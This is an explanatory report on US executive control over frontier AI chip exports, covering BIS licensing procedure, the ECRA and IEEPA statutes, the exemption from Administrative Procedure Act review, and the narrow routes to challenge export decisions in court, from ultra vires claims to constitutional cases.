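# Checks on Executive Control over Frontier AI Compute: Export Licensing, the Courts and Congress

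## How does the US executive decide who gets frontier AI chips?

An export control forbids sellers to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The United States applies such controls to weapons and to *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the dual-use rules have covered the most powerful AI chips. Developers need these chips, and data centers built from them, to train and run the most capable AI models. *Frontier compute* means both the chips and the data centers.

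The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues export licenses. The underlying power belongs to Congress, because the Constitution lets it regulate foreign commerce. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how Congress came to delegate part of that power to the President. Congress's first comprehensive peacetime export control statute, in 1949, named three purposes that still shape the system: protecting the domestic economy from shortages, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. In 1985 the Reagan administration moved licensing out of the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm to separate restricting exports from encouraging them.

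### Why control of a few suppliers gives one government leverage

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized processors running together for weeks or months, and few companies can make them. The leading designers outside China, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, are American. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of their designs. TSMC depends on the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the finished processors need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. American companies also supply the main chip-design software and much of the factory equipment. A government that can block sales at one of these points can make it much harder for a given buyer to build frontier AI. The US government controls several of these points and has negotiated with allies over others. According to the Congressional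 Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it worked with Japan and the Netherlands to align controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Congressional Research Service also describes limits to this leverage. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia built the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS then controlled those two chips, and Nvidia released the H20. China also has supplies that the United States needs. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

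### How US rules reach chips made abroad

US law can apply to the sale of an AI processor from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in the Gulf, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, in two ways. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product or that contains a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so the second condition covers nearly all of their output.

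A direct product rule also needs a destination or a buyer. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used such a rule against the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, claiming jurisdiction over chips that any firm made for Huawei with US technology or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added rules of this kind for chipmaking tools. The version for AI chips once applied to listed groups of countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere. It now applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

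A chip can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and still go to many buyers without a license. Whether a sale needs one depends on the destination, the buyer and the use, and the seller has to check each separately.

A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) also requires contract manufacturers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips for data centers, unless they can overcome the presumption by one of several approved routes. In November 2026 BIS narrowed those routes for chips from some foreign designers.

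### The two statutes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the standing statute for dual-use export controls. Congress passed it as part of that year's defense bill and, unlike its predecessors, it does not expire. BIS relies on it to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses and forbid unauthorized shipments. Criminal violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both, and civil penalties can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress also exempted action under ECRA from much of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which normally requires agencies to take public comment and lets injured parties sue. BIS could therefore put a major chip rule into force on the day it was published in January 2026, without prior comment, and its licensing decisions are not subject to ordinary judicial review.

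The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President restrict foreign economic dealings, but only after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Congress repeatedly let the older export statutes lapse, and Presidents filled each gap by declaring an emergency under IEEPA. According to Fergusson and colleagues, IEEPA kept the whole dual-use export control system in force from 1994 until ECRA replaced it in 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001. BIS still lists IEEPA among the authorities for its chip regulations, but ECRA is now the principal one.

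### One application, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to first establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The *Commerce Control List* sorts controlled goods into numbered entries. The H200 belongs in entry 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful AI processors. The main measure in that entry is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

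This sale needs a license because the chips go to China. As of November 19, 2026, the requirement also covers countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups together over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, including the Gulf states, Vietnam and much of Central Asia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might be diverted to forbidden buyers. Companies with American parents can still buy in those five countries without a license if the exporter files reports. The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, and began requiring licenses for some remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

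The buyer's identity alone can trigger the license requirement. A company headquartered in China needs a license for these chips even at a data center in a country where they would not otherwise require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to November 17, 2023. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that generally may not receive controlled US goods without a license. In September 2025 it extended the list to affiliates of some listed companies, then suspended the extension for a year from November 10 (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025).

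Nvidia now files an application with BIS. For this class of chip it must attach a set of certifications under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other things, Nvidia must certify that:

- the export will delay no American customer's order and divert no factory capacity from products for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
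- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Nvidia must also list certain remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export to confirm the chips' performance.

The reviewers then apply a *review policy*, which sets their starting point. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse the license unless the applicant can show why the case deserves an exception. Under *case-by-case review*, there is no default. Until January 2026, H200 sales to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS then switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the applicant supplies the certifications. It expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.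 More powerful chips for China still face the presumption of denial, and so does an H200 for the same Shenzhen company's data center in another country. Some sales have a presumption of approval. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations on these chips, applies one to high-bandwidth memory bound for China if the recipient's corporate parent is outside the embargoed countries.

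The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes what happens to a license application after filing, and Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out the steps for settling disputes. BIS checks the parties' reliability and any available intelligence. It can decide alone, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application they choose, and each may waive that right for kinds of cases that do not concern it.

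| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Time for a dissenting agency to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS approves, signals denial, returns or refers the application | 9 days | |
| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 days | |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce selects | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
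| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | The President | No limit | |

The periods add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. A case can last much longer, because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant, checking the buyer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government, and the President has no deadline.

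A license application moves to a higher level of review only when departments disagree about it. A department that wants a denial must state its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. A department that wants an approval doesn't have to do either, and one that doesn't respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Appeals must be in writing. Only an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation can appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of the dissenting department can appeal to the Review Board or the President. The applicant can speak to the Operating Committee in person, but nobody outside government can argue against the sale.

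If the departments agree, BIS issues the license, often with conditions. The license covers only the items, parties and uses in the application. A false statement voids it from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke it without notice. If BIS intends to deny the license, it must notify Nvidia within five days of that decision. The notice must state the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as national security and foreign policy permit, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. Nvidia has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and Nvidia then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. BIS can also return a flawed application without deciding it.

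Interagency license review works best as a check on one department's mistakes. It offers little protection against a choice the White House has already made, because the voting officials at every level serve the President. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held back actions against China during the 2025 tariff talks. Rules can also come from outside the bureau. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the text of the remote-access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, neither of which has a vote on a license.

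### Four tests of accountability

Accountability is a loose word. For decisions about chips, four questions make it specific enough to compare one procedure with another:

- Reasons: must the decision-maker state grounds that someone else can check against the law?
- Record: who can see the application, the agencies' recommendations and the decision?
- Reversal: who, other than the official who decided, can undo the decision?
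- Speed: can a reversal come while it still matters, before the chips have shipped or the seller has lost the market?

The answers depend heavily on whether the government is restricting or opening access to chips. A *restrictive decision* denies or limits access, for example by refusing a license or adding a party to the Entity List. A *permissive decision* opens access, for example by granting a license or leaving a rule unenforced. A change in review policy can be permissive even though BIS may still refuse every application that follows.

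When BIS refuses a company an export license, the company knows roughly how much harm it has suffered and whom to blame. It has a letter giving at least some reasons, money at stake, and lawyers to challenge the decision. A remedy usually remains possible, since BIS can grant the license a year later, though the customer may have gone elsewhere by then.

A wrongly granted license has no easily identifiable victim. It might strengthen a foreign military or speed up a rival AI program, but that harm would be spread across the whole public and might not be visible for years. The exporter is the only private party that sees the file, and it got what it asked for. BIS can revoke the license, but it has no practical way to recover chips that a foreign company has installed. American customers waiting for the same chips are the closest to identifiable victims, and the certifications on domestic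 supply give them some protection.

Refusals also cause harms that are spread across many people. Some stakeholders cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that controls push China to build its own chips and make American firms lose customers there. But a refused exporter has every reason to make that argument on the public's behalf, while nobody has a comparable stake in contesting an approval.

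In November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that Commerce had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that this was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that applicants had sought. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals came within six months. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) said that Mast had used a power under ECRA to publish the records. Tencent and its subsidiaries received clearance for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. This does not prove the approvals wrong,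 since some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and it is unclear how many of the chips reached China. But the public could not debate these approvals until Mast released the figures.

### Main AI chip decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS releases the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 25, 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widens the chip controls and revises the performance thresholds.
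- December 2, 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules.
- January 15, 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes the due-diligence rule for chip factories.
- April 2025: BIS requires Nvidia to obtain licenses for H20 sales to China.
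- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, on terms that give the government 15% of the proceeds.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies.
- November 10, 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for one year.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.
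- January 15, 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies need licenses for advanced chips wherever they operate.
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect, adds five countries to the license requirement and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 19, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman publishes records of chip licenses for China.

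## What can a court review when Commerce acts under ECRA?

Congress exempted most action under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so an exporter denied a license cannot bring the ordinary suit that the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* describes. The exporter still has a few narrow routes to court. The challengers in the two leading cases, both from 2022, used one of these routes and lost.

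### What the exemption removes

Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (sections 551, 553 through 559 and 701 through 706). Those functions include writing chip rules, deciding license applications and adding companies to the Entity List.

| APA sections | What they normally give | What ECRA leaves |
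|---|---|---|
| 553 | Notice of a proposed rule, a chance to comment, a statement of its basis, and usually 30 days before it takes effect | BIS may publish a rule and enforce it the same day |
| 554, 556 and 557 | A trial-like hearing where a statute calls for one | Hearings in penalty cases only |
| 555 and 558 | A brief statement of grounds when an agency refuses an application, and a license decision within a reasonable time | A general duty in ECRA to run a transparent licensing process, and BIS's own rules |
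| 701 to 706 | A lawsuit for people whom the agency injures, in which a court can cancel an arbitrary decision or order an overdue one | No such suit, except over boycott penalties |

The most serious loss for exporters is review for arbitrariness. In such a review, a judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that fits its decision, not whether the decision was wise. With such a claim, an exporter could make BIS explain why it refused one cloud company and approved a similar one.

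The exemption also blocks the usual way of challenging a false justification in court. In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) infers that the national-security rationale for the 2025 affiliates rule was a pretext for trade bargaining, because BIS suspended the rule when China agreed to lift restrictions on rare-earth exports. That inference is disputable, since a government can value a security measure and still trade it away. A judge in an APA case could examine the record and decide, but ECRA leaves no ordinary suit in which to raise the point.

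Congress replaced public comment with a much smaller duty in section 4821(c), which requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of proposed changes to the export regulations and to explain them. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, although a separate part of ECRA keeps licensing information confidential.

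Section 4821(a) has two exceptions, and both concern penalties. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4819(c)(2), requires Commerce to offer a hearing on the record before it fines a company, revokes its license as a punishment or bans it from exporting. That provision does not mention courts. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4843, covers companies that join foreign boycotts the United States opposes, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. It requires the same hearing and expressly allows ordinary judicial review. This clause applies only to violations of the boycott rules, although Teter treats it as a way to contest enforcement of the Entity List. Because Congress provided for court review of boycott penalties but not of other export penalties, a judge could easily conclude that the omission was deliberate.

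### How the exemption survived from 1949 to 2018

Congress first exempted export controls from judicial review in 1949. *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, Cordell's paper for a 1991 National Academies study, attributes this partly to the view in a 1949 Senate report that foreign policy belonged to the President and that judges had no expertise in it. Section 13(a) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA) kept the exemption.

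Unlike ECRA, the EAA let an applicant sue when Commerce missed the statute's deadlines for deciding on a license. Cordell thought this right was of little use, because a court could only order Commerce to decide, and Commerce could then refuse the license or return the application.

In 1984, the EAA had lapsed and President Reagan was keeping the export regulations in force under IEEPA. Commerce refused to license Nuclear Pacific, a maker of radiation-shielding windows, to supply nuclear power plants in India. The company sued, and Commerce asked the court to dismiss the case under the exemption in section 13(a). The judge declined because section 13(a) had lapsed with the rest of the EAA and IEEPA contained no similar bar. Commerce also argued that export control is too closely tied to foreign policy for any court to examine. The judge rejected that argument because the company was disputing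 how Commerce had applied its rules to one sale, not challenging national policy.

In 1988, while the EAA was in force, a challenger obtained judicial review despite the exemption. Commerce had accused Dart, an exporter of electronics manufacturing equipment, of shipping machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license. An administrative law judge (a hearing officer inside the agency) dismissed the charges because Commerce had not shown that Dart knew or should have known a license was necessary. An assistant secretary reversed that ruling, fined Dart $150,000 and barred Dart from exporting for 15 years. The EAA made the department's decision "final and not subject to judicial review." But it also allowed the department only to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's ruling, and the assistant secretary had reversed it. In *Dart v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held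 that it could enforce that limit.

Mehnert (1988), in *Court Finds Jurisdiction Over Department of Commerce Reversal of Export Control Denial*, called the ruling a landmark, but it was narrow. The judges would step in only where an agency had violated a clear and mandatory provision on its face, and they would send the case back to Commerce rather than decide it themselves. Cordell pointed out that an exporter could win such a suit and then lose again before the department.

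Later in 1988 Congress gave companies a right to appeal civil export penalties to the D.C. Circuit, but it kept license refusals exempt from judicial review. In June 1990 the House passed a bill that would have removed most of the exemption, keeping it only for discretionary decisions about which goods to control. The Senate committee's version had no such provision, and the George H. W. Bush administration objected to the House bill partly because of its effect on executive autonomy. Congress passed an export bill that autumn, and Bush pocket-vetoed it.

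ECRA restored the exemption in 2018 without the 1988 right of appeal or the right to sue over missed deadlines. Under the *Nuclear Pacific* judge's reasoning, exporters could have brought ordinary suits during the long periods when IEEPA kept the regulations in force, so ECRA narrowed their rights.

### The government's case for it

Supporters of the exemption first argue that BIS needs to act quickly. If BIS opened a draft chip rule for 60 days of comment, Chinese buyers would know what to stockpile and by when. This is a good reason to skip the comment period, but it does not justify barring suits after a rule takes effect, because buyers already know about the rule by then. The risk of injunctions is a better argument for barring suits. If a judge suspended a chip control for a month to study it, thousands of processors might leave the country, and a later ruling for BIS would not bring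 them back.

ECRA's comment exemption may also matter less than it seems, because the APA already excuses agencies from taking comment on foreign affairs functions. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal control over goods and technology crossing the border is such a function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* expected judges to decide for themselves whether it is, and a former official noted that ECRA already had its own exemption.

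BIS might refuse a buyer because of information from an informant or an intercepted message, and a full explanation could expose the source. BIS's *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) lets the government show classified evidence to a judge privately, without the other side present. The regulation doesn't create a right to sue, but it gives BIS a procedure for defending in court a decision based on secret evidence.

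Cordell accepted the objection that judges cannot readily tell whether a given chip would help a foreign military, but answered that APA review does not require them to. A court reviewing for arbitrariness defers to an agency's technical and policy judgments, and a separate doctrine keeps purely political questions out of court. Commerce could also object to the cost of more lawsuits. Cordell argued that litigation is expensive enough to discourage weak claims, and that officials document their decisions better when they expect a judge to read them.

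The government's strongest argument in court is that Congress chose the exemption deliberately. Congress enacted it in 1949, kept it in 1979 and 2018, and failed to enact the House's repeal in 1990, so judges have to apply it even if they doubt the policy.

The need for speed and secrecy justifies the exemption better for decisions that restrict exports than for those that allow them. Commerce does not need surprise to grant a license, and a court that paused the license would keep the chips in the United States while it considered the case. Section 4821(a) nonetheless exempts both kinds of decision.

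### The claim that survives: ultra vires review

Long before Congress passed the APA in 1946, people harmed by officials acting without legal authority could sue, and courts could order the officials to stop. Lawyers call this *ultra vires* review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers," and the suit needs no authorizing statute.

The modern rule comes from *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 Supreme Court case. The National Labor Relations Board had placed professional and other employees in a single bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it, which the Board's statute forbade. No statute gave the professionals a way to contest the order. The Court allowed their suit because the Board had used a power that Congress had specifically withheld.

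Two decisions in July 2022 settled how this applies to ECRA. The first was the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of aiding 53 export violations by carrying aircraft parts and equipment to listed recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx's screening software flagged a customer only when the name exactly matched one on the Entity List, so it missed customers whose address matched but whose name differed. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that ECRA does not allow BIS to hold carriers liable for aiding a violation whether or not they knew of it.

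FedEx also argued for a less demanding test. It said Congress had withdrawn only APA review, so a court could still decide whether Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, much as it would in an ordinary case. The judges refused because that would have restored the type of suit Congress had abolished. Under their test, an error of law is not enough, and the agency must have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand." FedEx could not identify such a line. ECRA requires willfulness for criminal penalties but specifies no mental state for civil ones, and the court had accepted a similar reading of the regulation in 1993.

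Eleven days later the court applied the same test to the Entity List. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States accuses the government of detaining Uyghurs and forcing them to work. In July 2020 Commerce listed the company along with ten others, stating that it used forced labor. Changji denied this, petitioned for removal, and then sued. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have suspended the listing during the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) sets three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

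- Congress has not expressly barred all review, so that any bar is only implied.
- The challenger has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory."

ECRA challengers usually meet the first two conditions, because section 4821(a) bars APA review but not every kind of suit, and ECRA provides no other route to review. By the time of the FedEx appeal, the government no longer contested either point, so nearly every case depends on whether Commerce violated a statutory prohibition.

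Changji argued that ECRA does not allow Commerce to list a company for human-rights abuses. Section 4813(a)(2) tells Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to" a particular paragraph of the statute. That paragraph covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph.

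The court relied on a catch-all provision, Section 4813(a)(16), which lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, so long as it is "not otherwise prohibited by law." Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and no provision forbids listing a company for that reason. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list for human-rights abusers. They invoked several canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes, including one under which naming some grounds for listing implies that Congress excluded the others. The court replied that canons can settle a close case but cannot create a clear prohibition.

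In addition to applying the demanding test, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the executive, as judges customarily do on foreign affairs and national security.

Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing. The judges doubted that a breach of an agency's own rules can ever support an ultra vires claim. They reasoned that Congress presumably wants courts to enforce the limits Congress wrote, but that this presumption does not extend to limits an agency sets for itself. Even if such claims were possible, this one would have failed, because weighing the facts behind a listing would bring back the APA review that ECRA bars. Most of the detailed promises to exporters, including the promise to explain a refusal, are in BIS's regulations, so no court can enforce them if the judges' doubt is right.

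Teter calls the catch-all reading poor and thinks other courts should reject it. The criticism has force, since Congress linked the listing power to one paragraph and the ruling leaves that link with little effect. Teter also suggests a way around the decision. Human rights are among ECRA's purposes, while a control that BIS adopts purely as an economic bargaining tool would have less support in the statute. A challenger would still need a clear prohibition. The passages Teter relies on, such as the advice to limit unilateral controls and protect American competitiveness, are policy statements that leave the balance to Commerce. ECRA has few firm commands, but its ban on license application fees and its requirement to notify Congress before changing the regulations appear to be two of them.

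*Changji Esquel* was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that the company was unlikely to win. Teter notes that no other appeals court appears to have considered a similar case, and another circuit might once have been more open to such a challenge. The Supreme Court made that less likely in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The Commission had licensed a private company to store nuclear waste in West Texas. The state and a local landowner, Fasken, objected, but neither had been a formal party to the licensing proceeding, which the statute requires for a court challenge. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard them anyway on an ultra vires theory and canceled the license.

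The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It warned that ultra vires review could become an "easy end-run" around the limits Congress sets on lawsuits, and it adopted the D.C. Circuit's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass," meaning a desperate last attempt. The challengers failed partly because they had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as something more extreme, and partly because they had another way to get judicial review. They could seek to become parties and appeal if the Commission refused them.

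The ruling is mixed for exporters under ECRA. The ground that challengers had another route to court does not apply, because a refused applicant has none. The warning about disguised arguments does apply, and it covers most complaints an exporter would have. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts thought the decision might limit ultra vires review more widely. The case was also brought by outsiders, who were challenging a license that an agency had granted. Outsiders would be in an even weaker position under ECRA, which gives them no proceeding to join, and they would also have to prove standing.

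### Does *Loper Bright* help?

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A challenger might hope that both 2022 rulings are out of date because they compared ultra vires review with *Chevron*.

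*Loper Bright* probably does not let courts independently review Commerce's reading of ECRA. The Supreme Court based that decision largely on section 706 of the APA, which tells judges to decide all relevant questions of law, and section 4821(a) makes section 706 inapplicable to actions under ECRA. But the Court also relied on the constitutional role of judges. *Is Trade Special*, a paper for a conference of the US Court of International Trade, identifies both grounds. If the constitutional ground is sufficient by itself, the decision would apply to ECRA too.

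Deference in ECRA cases also has a source other than *Chevron*. In a 2024 sanctions case, the government argued that deference to the Treasury's sanctions office comes from the separation of powers, not *Chevron* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The D.C. Circuit had justified its extra deference in foreign affairs on much the same grounds. That tradition may be weakening. Donohue (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* essay, finds courts less willing than before to defer on matters touching national security, and Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the Court made no explicit exception for such matters in *Loper Bright*.

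Even without any deference to Commerce, the harder obstacle would remain. In an ultra vires case, a judge interpreting ECRA independently would still have to find a clear prohibition to rule against the agency. Ambiguity once favored the agency because of *Chevron*, and it still does in these cases because a prohibition open to two readings is not clear.

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, also predicts that courts will uphold broad national-security listings, for a different reason. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency discretion, and terms such as "national security" may do so. Moloney still sees a risk for BIS because its public notices often don't explain in detail why a company poses a threat, and recommends that officials give listed parties facts and cite the provision they rely on. That would be good practice, but under *Changji Esquel* a court is unlikely to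 require it. The main effect of *Loper Bright* may be on BIS's position relative to other agencies, since most of them lost a major advantage in court in 2024 while BIS kept nearly all of its own when acting under ECRA.

### Constitutional claims and the encryption cases

Section 4821(a) exempts Commerce's actions under ECRA from the APA but not from the Constitution. A company can still bring a constitutional claim under the federal courts' general jurisdiction, and judges require very clear language before concluding that Congress meant to bar one. The D.C. Circuit recently confirmed in *Sidak v. ITC* that such a claim does not need a statute to authorize it and can sometimes proceed before the agency has finished. But Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes that holding as narrow, partly because the agency did not raise an argument that might have defeated the suit.

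Constitutional claims are easier to bring to court than to win. FedEx argued that punishing a carrier without proof of knowledge violated due process. The district court rejected the claim because the rule was rationally connected to national security, and FedEx did not appeal that ruling. As Cordell noted, nobody has a general constitutional right to trade with foreign countries. A foreign company on the Entity List may have no due process rights unless it has property or a substantial presence in the United States.

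Teter considers two other claims. A company could argue that ECRA delegates so much power that it violates the *nondelegation doctrine*, which requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts rarely strike down a statute on this ground, and ECRA lists many policies for Commerce to pursue. The argument would be stronger if the government claimed that it could restrict exports for any reason. A company could also claim that a control had taken its property, but if it won, it would receive compensation and the control would stay in place.

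Challengers have had more success with the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required licenses to export encryption software, and it treated posting source code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued in 1995 because the State Department would not let him freely publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judge ruled the same way in 1997, after the President moved these controls to Commerce. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again.

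Other challengers did less well. The State Department had let Philip Karn export a cryptography book but not a disk containing the same code. In 1996 a judge in Washington held that a statute barred review of how the department had classified the disk, but considered and rejected Karn's constitutional claims. In 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules were valid.

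These cases do little to help a chip seller, because a processor is not a form of expression. They would matter more if BIS required a license to publish chip designs or the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

### Penalty cases and appeals inside BIS

A company that BIS accuses of a violation gets more procedure than one that BIS refuses a license, because it can present evidence to an administrative law judge. Under BIS's *Review by Under Secretary*, the judge's ruling in most cases is only a recommendation, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS makes the final decision. ECRA provides no appeal of that decision to a court. The company can try an ultra vires or constitutional claim, which it should file in a district court. Micei International followed Commerce's instructions and filed in the D.C. Circuit, where Judge Griffith wrote in 2010 that the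 company had come to the wrong court.

Another defense comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury before the Securities and Exchange Commission can impose a fine. Miller & Chevalier thinks the ruling could limit export penalties too. The government can respond that the Court also recognized that agencies may decide some matters without a jury, and gave foreign commerce as an example. Criminal defendants already have a right to a jury, and prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful.

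A refused applicant can appeal inside Commerce under part 756 of the export regulations. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who may hand it to a deputy or, under the current Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text, to another BIS official. In 2013, BIS excluded from this process challenges to regulations, most penalties and refusals to take a company off the Entity List. The current exclusions also cover two other lists of restricted foreign parties. A company on the Entity List can only ask the interagency committee that makes the listings to reconsider. According to Moloney, that committee adds a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

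### One refusal, every route

Suppose BIS refuses to let Nvidia sell the 10,000 H200 chips to the cloud company in Shenzhen, and its letter gives no reason except that the sale would harm national security.

Nvidia first appeals within Commerce, where it can argue that the letter lacks the specifics that BIS's regulations normally require. The appeal is its best chance of getting an explanation, but the Under Secretary, who decides it, runs the bureau that refused the license. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

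If the appeal fails, Nvidia's natural next step would be an APA suit, which the government would have dismissed under section 4821(a). Nvidia would then recast its complaint as an ultra vires claim. *Changji Esquel* casts doubt on such claims when they rest on BIS's regulations, so Nvidia would do better to rely on ECRA's own licensing provision, which directs Commerce to set up a procedure that gives applicants transparency about the reason for a denial. That sounds mandatory, but the government would reply that Congress ordered only a procedure, that BIS has one, and that a lapse in a single case violates only the regulation. A judge could read the text either way, and under the ultra vires test a close question goes to the government.

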